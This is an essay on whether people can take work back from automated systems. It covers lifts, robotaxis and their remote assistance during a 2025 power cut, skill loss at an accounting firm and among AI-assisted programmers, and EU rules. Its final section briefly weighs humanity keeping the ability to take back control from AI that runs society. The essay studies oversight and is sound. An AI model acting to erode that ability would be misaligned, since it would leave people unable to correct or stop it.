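Hospitals that adopted AI and electronic records kept their doctors and nurses, but some owners of automated systems remove the manual controls. Building owners did this with lifts in the twentieth century and have had little reason to regret it. Carmakers are now doing it with driverless taxis, which can block other people's way when they stop.

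### How lifts lost their attendants

A lift attendant drove the car with a lever, lined it up with each floor by eye, and opened and closed the doors. Push-button lifts existed by the 1890s, but large buildings kept their attendants for another half-century. Many passengers distrusted a lift with nobody in charge, and no machine could yet coordinate a bank of lifts at rush hour. But relying on attendants left buildings vulnerable to strikes. In September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers went on strike in New York, and many office workers could not get to their desks.

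Automatic dispatching for groups of lifts arrived around 1950, and attendants disappeared from most buildings over the following decades. The economist James Bessen found in 2016 that automation had eliminated only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator.

Several devices took over parts of the attendant's job. Automatic levelling lined the car up with each floor, which attendants had done by eye, and door locks kept the car from moving while the doors were open. Stop buttons, alarms and telephones let passengers stop the car or call for help. The brake that grips the rails if the car descends too fast was already a century old. Mechanics and fire crews free people from lifts that get stuck.

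Owners also kept controls for firefighters. In the United States and many other countries, they can use a key to call a lift to the ground floor and then run it from inside the car.

Lifts without attendants have a good safety record. The Center for Construction Research and Training, an American safety institute, estimates that lift and escalator accidents kill about 30 people a year in the United States, almost half of them people working on or near the equipment. Americans take roughly 18 billion lift trips a year, by the industry's estimate, so about one passenger dies per billion trips. With so few deaths, attendants could not have prevented many. The figures do not show that removing attendants made lifts safer, because door locks and inspections improved over the same decades.

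### Why it worked

A lift can stop safely in its shaft while the passengers wait. Lifts usually fail one at a time, and the people who repair them every day also know how to get passengers out.

Attendants were also a poor fallback for the failures that remained. If the power failed or the brake engaged, the attendant was stuck along with everyone else. Staffing a lift for 12 hours a day, six days a week, takes 72 hours of work a week, or nearly two full-time wages, and few owners would pay that to spare their passengers an occasional wait.

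The main evidence against this reading comes from blackouts, when many lifts fail at once. After the power failed in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, fire crews carried out hundreds of lift rescues in and around Madrid. If a city has 50 crews and each rescue takes 40 minutes, freeing people from 300 lifts takes four hours. A wait that long could be dangerous for a passenger who is ill. Attendants would not have shortened it, though they might have calmed people and noticed who needed help first. Emergency power that brings each lift to the nearest floor is a better solution than attendants.

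A stopped lift doesn't get in the way of the fire engine coming to help. A stopped car can.

### American rules that assumed a driver

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and can investigate a certification afterwards. The standards were written when every car had a driver, so they refer to things like a foot-operated brake and mirrors the driver can see. In 2022 NHTSA changed its crash protection rules to allow for vehicles without a steering wheel or a driver's seat, but other standards still assumed a driver.

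A company that wants to leave out these controls can ask for an exemption. Amazon's Zoox builds a driverless taxi that has never had a steering wheel. The company first received an exemption for demonstrations. In July 2026 it won approval for limited commercial use, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The exemption covers at most 2,500 cars a year, as Popa (2026) reports in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*.

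Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every applicable standard. It began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. Tesla holds that the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to the car, according to DaSilva's *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (2026). NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on treating standards as inapplicable. The agency's notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), lists about 1,000 vehicles.

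Tesla had answered NHTSA's 21 questions by early November, but the public version of its reply contains no information, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge Tesla's argument that the car meets the standards. If it does, it needs no exemption, and the limit of 2,500 cars a year would not apply.

In June 2026 regulators proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for self-driving cars (Richman, 2026, *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed*). Despite the article's title, this was still only a proposal. A permanent change would let other manufacturers leave out the pedal without asking for individual exemptions.

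### Remote assistance

When a robotaxi meets a situation its software cannot resolve, it can send a request to a person in an operations centre. At Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, software assigns the request to an agent with the right training. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car's software checks the suggestion against its sensor data and may reject it. The exchange usually takes seconds.

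Remote staff generally advise driverless vehicles rather than drive them. Aurora's driverless trucks cannot accept remote steering or braking, according to Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026), a reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey. If nobody answers a truck's request for advice, it should pull off the road by itself. Waymo told the same inquiry that its only tool for moving a car remotely can edge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and that staff had used it only in training as of February 2026. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

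Advisers cost much less than drivers. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is less than two minutes of paid agent time per ride. Unlike a driver, one agent can serve about 43 cars, provided they seldom need help at the same moment.

Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their driverless cars need human help, and all of them refused to disclose it. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. If so, the number of requests would overstate how much the cars depend on people, but the company could instead publish how many answers changed what a car did.

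Remote advice can also be wrong. Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but his office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The case shows that the software and the adviser can both miss the same danger, though one case cannot show how often the software fails to catch bad advice.

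### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

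Waymo (2026) told the California commission that regulates passenger services that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or sending them back to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m. the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so SFCTA, the county transport authority, seems to have counted stops as cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The car drove on after more than 96% of the stops. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

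People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and the emergency services moved at least two of the cars. Waymo's cars still had steering wheels, so a firefighter could get in and drive one away. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes to reach Waymo.

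### When every car asks at once

A rough calculation shows how quickly demand can outrun the staff. The number of agents who are busy at any moment is

A = N × r × h

where N is the number of cars, r is the number of requests each car makes per hour, and h is the time an agent spends on each, in hours. Suppose a request takes 30 seconds. If 829 cars each make one request an hour, they keep about seven agents busy. If each makes ten, they need 69, which is almost everyone Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Beyond that point, requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and the queue grows until demand falls.

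Waymo has not published the request rate or the handling time, and the 829 cars were not all in the area at once, so the real figures may be quite different. But a company that sets staffing by average demand will face the same problem whenever one event makes most of its cars request help.

Robotaxis waiting for help can also lengthen the queue by blocking others. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted such blocking in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Agents may then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each request as independent. Smith also suspected that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

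An operator can hire more agents, take cars off the road sooner, or build cars that need less help. Keeping enough agents for the worst evening of the year would leave most of them idle on other days, as with the extra flight plan staff that Britain's air traffic company decided not to hire. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Air traffic managers restrict departures in a similar way. Reducing the number of cars works best if the operator acts before the queue forms, but Waymo suspended rides almost an hour after requests surged.

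Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars about a regional power cut. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that, according to a manager who spoke to the city's supervisors, the cars can now cross junctions where the traffic lights are out in such a power cut without asking for help. This change seems sensible, since the cars had already crossed many such junctions. But it also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution, so the company should watch for errors that an agent would have caught.

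The change addresses one cause of a surge. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco after the fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

An earthquake would be a harder test than the December power cut. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote staff can do nothing without a connection. Waymo told Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over on their own if they lose contact. Unless the company tests this, it will be a while before anyone knows how well hundreds of cars do it at once on damaged streets.

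Smith argues that engineers should not count every stop as safe. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 car handles its own failures within its operating area, while a level 3 car depends on a person who is ready to respond. If a car pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably level 3. The distinction is useful because a company can truthfully call a car driverless even though the city depends on someone answering the car's requests.

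Much of the burden fell on people who had not chosen to rely on robotaxis. Smith writes that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives agreed that first responders were doing too much of the work of removing its cars. They would not disclose the number of cars per agent or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

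### The freeway restriction of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

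Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, including Los Angeles and Phoenix. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the pause was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

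Human controls are hard to do without on freeways, because a car that stops in a fast lane endangers everyone behind it. Someone also has to interpret cones, flares and a police officer's gestures within seconds, with no time to wait for advice. A steering wheel would not solve these problems if the car were empty or its passengers were looking at their phones.

But it was easy to return freeway driving to people. The robotaxis kept working on city streets, and anyone in a hurry could use a car with a human driver. The fallback was the millions of people who still drive, and it cost Waymo nothing to maintain. California could therefore act on two incidents in which nobody was hurt, without waiting for a serious crash. The decision would have been much harder if most commuters had depended on driverless cars.

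### The harm from keeping people in control

Human drivers are a dangerous fallback. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in the places where Waymo operates. Over the 4 million miles that Waymo's cars drove each week in early 2026, human drivers would have had 16 injury crashes, compared with about three for the driverless cars. Preventing about 13 injury crashes a week would outweigh many evenings of blocked streets.

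The estimate comes from the company, and it has limits even if it is accurate. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out ambulances held up behind stalled cars and near misses with road crews. It is also weak evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison. A bad software update could also raise the crash rate for the whole fleet overnight. Still, the reduction could be well below 82% and remain large.

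Controls can lead to deaths if people use them. The table is based on the assumption that people who take the wheel crash as often as comparable drivers do today.

| Share of miles that people drive | Injury crashes, compared with people driving all the miles | Increase over fully driverless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | None |
| 5% | 22% | 23% |
| 10% | 26% | 46% |
| 50% | 59% | 228% |

If people drive only a tenth of the miles, injury crashes rise by almost half. The true increase could be larger, since people who seldom drive would probably drive worse. Requiring drivers to do a minimum amount of practice would therefore cause injuries, unless they practised in simulators or on closed tracks. Airline pilots can practise more safely, with a colleague beside them.

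This is a good argument against asking robotaxi passengers to drive. A passenger may be drunk, asleep or a child, and many people call a taxi because they can't drive. It is a weaker argument against keeping any controls in the car, because a company can lock them. If only a technician or a firefighter can unlock the wheel, people will drive almost no extra miles.

### When removing the controls is justified

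Lifts and robotaxis differ most in what happens after they stop.

| | Lift | Robotaxi on a city street | Robotaxi on a freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it may stop | In its shaft | At the kerb, in a lane or at a junction | On the shoulder or in a fast lane |
| Who is at risk from a bad stop | The passengers | Also people waiting for an ambulance or fire engine | Also people in the cars behind |
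| What can stop many at once | A power cut | A power cut, a network failure or a software fault | A network failure or a software fault |
| Who can move it | Mechanics and firefighters | Company crews, tow trucks and emergency services | The same, often with police to hold back traffic |

An owner can justifiably remove the controls if people would rarely use them well and if the machine can stop and wait for help without putting others at risk. Lifts meet both conditions. Robotaxis meet the first for passengers, and given the crash figures, it would be a mistake to require a steering wheel for them. During the December power cut, Waymo's cars did not reliably meet the second condition on city streets, and its crews could not clear them quickly enough.

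The gap is small enough to close without putting a driver back in every car. The operator could keep a locked or plug-in control for moving a disabled car at walking speed, like the firefighter's key in a lift. This matters more for a car with no steering wheel, because an emergency crew cannot get in and drive it away, and the alternative, a tow truck, has to get through the same traffic.

Regulators could also ask for evidence before large numbers of such cars reach the road. For example, an operator could run a drill on a quiet night, cutting the connection to 100 cars and recording how many left the traffic lanes by themselves and how long crews took to clear the rest. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University, on the need to regulate how operators use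 remote staff. A good first rule would limit how long cars wait for remote help during a surge in requests, because the company could then choose between adding staff and using cars that need less help.

The yearly limit on Zoox's exemption lets regulators learn from a few thousand cars before allowing more. If Tesla's reading of the rules prevails, NHTSA will need another way to slow the rollout if the results are bad. There are still very few cars without controls compared with cars that people can drive, so a mistake would be easy to correct for now, but replacing a large fleet built without steering wheels would take years.

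## Office and software work: taking tasks back from machines

An office can keep its staff and equipment and still be unable to take a task back from a machine, because the staff may no longer know how to do it by hand. An accounting firm in northern Europe discovered this after 2015, when it stopped using a program that had done one of its accountants' harder tasks for seven years.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

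The task was to keep track of fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. A company spreads the cost of these assets over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In this firm's country, the yearly depreciation in a company's accounts often differs from the amount on its tax return, and someone has to record the difference. Otherwise, the gap between the two sets of figures grows and its cause becomes hard to trace.

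*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps the books of many other companies. In 2008 it bought a program that calculated depreciation and filled in the tax forms. The program rarely made mistakes, and its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants were still legally responsible for the results, but they stopped checking them and rarely looked at the explanations the program could give for its calculations. One recalled pasting the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax office.

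The firm had a plan for keeping the skill. One accountant attended outside training and passed on what they learned. Managers encouraged the others to attend but did not require it, and never tested what anyone knew. This fallback was nominal and depended on one person, who left soon after managers decided to drop the program.

The firm dropped the old program to simplify its IT. The new system had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. They could not tell the managers which features they would miss, because they did not know everything the old program had done. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the case, quotes an accountant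 who said it took a year to notice.

These accountants had forgotten, or had never learned, that a part of their job existed, so they kept producing wrong figures without knowing it. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects at least knows that he or she has to fly the plane.

Consultants from the old program's vendor traced the errors and produced correct tax reports. The accountants studied tax law and worked out the program's methods from old client files, which they could still open. The firm held workshops, made outside training compulsory and had the staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. The firm had to pay the consultants and use staff time, though Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no figures.

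The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. By the time of the 2018 report, the researchers had found only three people who had used both systems. One of them had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. Still, the case supports Frimpong's claim about "capability debris" better than his own two examples do, because it follows the staff after the system had gone.

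The firm may have been right to let the skill lapse. It had seven years of cheaper work, and its accounting manager said that doing the task by hand almost wiped out the profit on it, so the savings may have justified two hard years of relearning. Its clearer mistake was switching off the program without first having the accountants do a few clients' assets by hand and comparing the results with the program's. That test would probably have exposed the missing entries within weeks.

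### Firms that cut staff and changed their minds

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much sooner. At the end of July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The union said calls were actually increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones.

Within weeks the bank told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had not considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers stay, move to another job in the bank or take redundancy. The 45 jobs were less than 2% of its 2,400 contact centre staff. The bank had misjudged how much work the bot would save, but it had not yet lost the workers' skills, so we can learn little from the case about how hard it is to rebuild a fallback.

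Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it would recruit people again. Klarna kept the chatbot, so it needed people for only part of the work, and customer service agents are fairly easy to find and train.

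Information Age also lists IBM among the companies that rehired staff after replacing them with AI, but this example is weaker. IBM's chief executive said that AI had taken over the work of a few hundred people in human resources and that the company had hired more programmers and salespeople. Those hires were in other parts of the business, so they don't show that people took back the human resources work.

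### When every firm relies on the same pool of workers

Klarna could recruit because other companies still employed and trained customer service agents. The accounting firm could call the vendor's consultants and send its staff to courses. In both cases other organizations had paid to maintain the skill, so one firm could give it up with little loss.

The worked example can show how this breaks down. There, giving up the fallback and rebuilding it if necessary was the cheapest plan as long as the rebuild cost was below 10. Now suppose the rebuild cost depends on what other firms do:

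*R* = 4 + 12*g*

Here *g* is the share of firms that have given up the skill. The numbers are again illustrative and in millions of dollars.

The first firm to consider giving up its fallback faces a rebuild cost of 4. Its expected cost is 0.2 × (4 + 2 + 5) = 2.2 if it gives up the fallback and 3.4 if it keeps it for now, so it gives it up. If all the others make the same calculation in the same year, *g* becomes 1 and the rebuild cost rises to 16. Rebuilding then costs more than tolerating the failures, and each firm's expected cost is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4. Every firm is worse off than if all had kept their fallbacks, even though each made a sensible choice given what it saw.

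If firms decide one after another and can see the pool of workers shrinking, the later ones should keep the skill once half the firms have given it up, when the cost of rebuilding it reaches 10. This offers some protection, but not if the firms all use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, because they would then compete for the same few experts.

The accounting firm could also get help from its software vendor, which had to employ people who understood depreciation because they wrote the rules into the program. A company that sells a general AI model may have no accountant who could come and help.

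### How much code AI writes

Software firms may be the first to find out how small the pool of people who can take work back from machines can get. About three-quarters of new code at Google is now AI-generated, up from about half in late 2025, according to Singh and colleagues. At Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, the share was over 90% in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. Engineers at both companies still review the code and are responsible for it.

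The size of the fallback is better judged by how much code people could produce alone than by these shares, which directly measure only who writes it now. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If they went back to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 2% as much, an even smaller share than British staff managed when they typed in flight plans.

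But lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by 40%, 140% and 180%, but the gains in finished software were much smaller. A firm that lost its AI would therefore lose much less useful work than the volume of code suggests, at least at first.

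A team that took programming back from an AI would also have to maintain everything the AI had already written. An engineer who takes over a program has to learn what it does before they can change it safely, and this takes longer if no colleague ever knew.

### Learning to program with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who use AI learn less about the code they produce. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Half of them were given an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request, and the other half worked without one. After a warm-up, everyone had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, then took a quiz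 without AI.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the group without AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the other group, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more mistakes during the task and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

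Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
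| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who handed over everything, and scored far higher on the quiz. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own methods, so the more curious or able engineers may have been the ones who asked questions. The result therefore doesn't establish that firms should teach this way of working. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

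A second experiment comes closer to a takeover. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code and then added features to it without the agent.

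The students with the agent built a better game, faster, but understood their code much less well. They did slightly better at adding the features, because they started from code that worked. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison may mislead, since a student who built a good game without an agent was probably a stronger programmer to begin with. Good code partly made up for poor understanding on this 20-minute task, but it may do so less well when someone has to fix an urgent fault in a program with a million lines.

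Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of letting AI do their practice improved more slowly, but those who had qualified for elite contests where AI is banned did not. This may be because the elite contests select people who use AI to learn. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before, so they may only have changed their methods. To find out, researchers would need to test whether developers can still find a bug when the AI can't.

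### When the AI is unavailable

Software development can usually stop safely. If programmers can't work for an afternoon, the programs they have finished keep running, and customers may notice nothing. The exception is a fault or security hole in a running system, which somebody has to find and fix quickly. A software firm's human fallback can therefore be much smaller than its staff, but it has to include people good at finding errors, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's AI group did worst.

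Outages so far have been mild tests of whether developers can work without AI. When Anthropic's services failed on 10 September 2025, developers joked about having to code "like cavemen", and the company had announced a fix by early afternoon US Eastern time, according to Slashdot's *Developers Joke About 'Coding Like Cavemen' As AI Service Suffers Major Outage* (2025). Many firms can switch to another company's model during such an outage, or wait for it to end. No published study seems to have measured what developers produced during the 2025 outage or the one on 3 September 2026.

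The closest thing to a measured outage was Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI* compares 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. Less experienced Italian users produced more and better code without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise. Experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Other analyses of the ban disagree about its average effect. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for almost anyone to have forgotten how to program, and some Italians got round it. A ban today would remove far better tools from people who have used them for years.

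A firm could learn more from the next outage by comparing teams that use the failed service with teams that use a different one. It should measure how long each team takes to repair faults, because the number of commits will fall whether or not anyone has lost skill.

People may also lose the other tools they need. GitHub was down for more than seven hours on one day in 2026 because it could not handle a new peak in traffic, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. Monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. AI agents probably account for much of that growth, given what Demirer and colleagues found. Even programmers who could work without AI had trouble sharing their changes that day. A firm that wants a fallback therefore needs its own copy of its code and a way to release an urgent fix from it.

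The holding cost of keeping engineers in practice looks modest. Suppose they work without AI on one of the 21 working days in a month. If AI makes them 2.8 times as productive, as a 180% rise in commits would suggest, the firm loses 64% of that day's output, or about 3% of the month's. If AI raises finished output by only 30%, the firm loses about 1% of the month's output. Nobody knows whether one day a month is enough. Engineers would best spend it repairing deliberately broken copies of the firm's own systems, because that is the work they would have to take over in an emergency.

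Firms can also change how beginners use AI. Singh and colleagues note that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. This takes a few minutes per task and may maintain some of their skill at thinking through problems, though not at coding.

### Scoring which jobs to automate

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a series of five tests, or gates, for any job that a company might automate. A job passes the first if automating it would save at least 15%. The others score four risks from 0 to 1, and a job fails any gate where it scores 0.70 or more.

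Two of the scores concern the human fallback. The first measures the loss of tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully write down:

0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*

Here *κ* is how much of the job's judgement the company could write down, *IR* is how hard the knowledge would be to replace, and *CM* is how much damage errors would do. The second score measures the loss of resilience:

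0.35 × *RC* + 0.35 × *AD* + 0.30 × *CR*

*RC* is high if the company has no manual backup and can't tolerate downtime. *AD* reflects how well the automated system would detect new kinds of threat, and *CR* rises with the number of other automated systems that depend on it. A job that fails either gate stays with people. The remaining two scores cover future regulation and public trust, and a job that fails one of them is shared between people and AI.

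In the researchers' examples, a company would automate invoice entry, which scores 0.00 for tacit knowledge and 0.23 for resilience. It would keep people to sort incoming technical incidents (0.82 for resilience) and to review the design of its computer systems (0.80 for tacit knowledge). The profiles are invented, though the results sound sensible. The weights come from discussions among the lab's own staff, and nobody has yet published a comparison of the scores with the outcomes of real decisions.

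The weights may matter less than the cut-off. In one example, a loan approval job has no manual backup, poor detection of new threats and three dependent systems. Its three component scores are 0.64, 0.58 and 0.60. The job passes the resilience gate whatever the weights, because the total cannot exceed 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.60 it would fail. The researchers' regulatory gate would still keep a person supervising in Britain, but a bank that relied on the resilience score alone would automate the job with no way to return it to people.

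The protocol also has only a yes-or-no question about whether a manual backup exists, and the accounting firm could have answered yes. It would be better to ask when people last did the job without the system and how well it went.

Another measure calculates how much of a whole process is automated, weighting each step by the time it takes. A share of 80% or more triggers a warning, unless regulation requires a person at any step. But someone who supervises one step of a five-step loan application gets no practice at the other four. The exception therefore turns off the warning even if the company's staff could not run the process themselves.

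The protocol is still useful as a list of questions to ask before automating, when the answers can still change the decision. It mainly lacks an option to automate a job fully and pay for people to practice it regularly. For many jobs, that would be cheaper than keeping people in them and safer than letting the skill lapse.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act puts duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to appoint competent overseers.

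These articles cover supervising and stopping the system, but they do not require anyone to be able to do its work. A bank could comply with a credit officer who understands the AI's scores, can overrule any of them and knows how to switch the AI off, even if the bank could not process a day's applications without it. Neither article specifies how many people must be available, which adds to the gap Gan and Gan noted about how overseers keep up their skill. An officer who never assesses an application unaided may also become worse at judging when to overrule the AI, so a lack of practice could weaken the oversight that the law does require.

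Most of the systems described above would not be subject to these duties anyway, because bookkeeping programs, customer service bots and coding assistants are not normally high-risk under the Act, even if a firm depends on them completely.

The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Under these dates, organisations have at least another year to name competent overseers.

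Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European financial firms to test their continuity plans every year and to have an exit strategy for outside technology services that support critical functions. The strategy must let them move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. A bank can meet this requirement by planning to move to a second AI supplier, so the rule does not guarantee that people could do the work. Regulators could build on the yearly test by requiring banks to run part of it with every AI system off and report how much of the day's work their staff completed and how many errors they made.

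## Whole societies: could people take control back from AI?

The takeovers that went well all relied on something that had not failed. Ukrainian crews reconnected their substations to a working grid, and the accounting firm hired consultants from its old software vendor. If AI ran most of an economy and its government, the power supply, the experts and the officials who could order humans to take over might all depend on that same AI.

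### The case for keeping the option

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Humanity may be confused about what is ultimately worth aiming for, so preserving its ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it has great option value. He imagines a reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but turned out to be dismal.

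Another philosopher, Will MacAskill, applies the idea to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he lists "preserving optionality" among the conditions that would put a society on course for a good future. A society can see the value of keeping options open before it knows what future it wants, just as a teenager with no career in mind can see the value of a good education.

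Neither of them argues for standing still. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it will eventually run out and crash, so it does better to burn fuel faster and reach space. Using AI widely could therefore help keep options open, if it brings knowledge and helps countries cooperate.

Applied to human takeover, the argument needs four premises:

- Nobody knows how AI systems that run a society will behave over decades.
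- People will learn more about this while they can still act on it.
- A full handover would be hard to undo.
- People who kept the option would use it well enough.

A rough formula shows how these fit together. A society should keep its fallback if

*p* × *t* × *w* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *d*

Here *p* is the chance that AI control goes badly wrong, *t* the chance that people then find out in time, *w* the chance that they decide to take over, and *q* the chance that the takeover works. *L* is the loss a successful takeover would prevent, *c* the total holding cost, and *d* the expected damage from people misusing the power to take over. The third premise affects *L*, because if a handover were easy to undo, people could rebuild the fallback later and would lose much less by giving it up.

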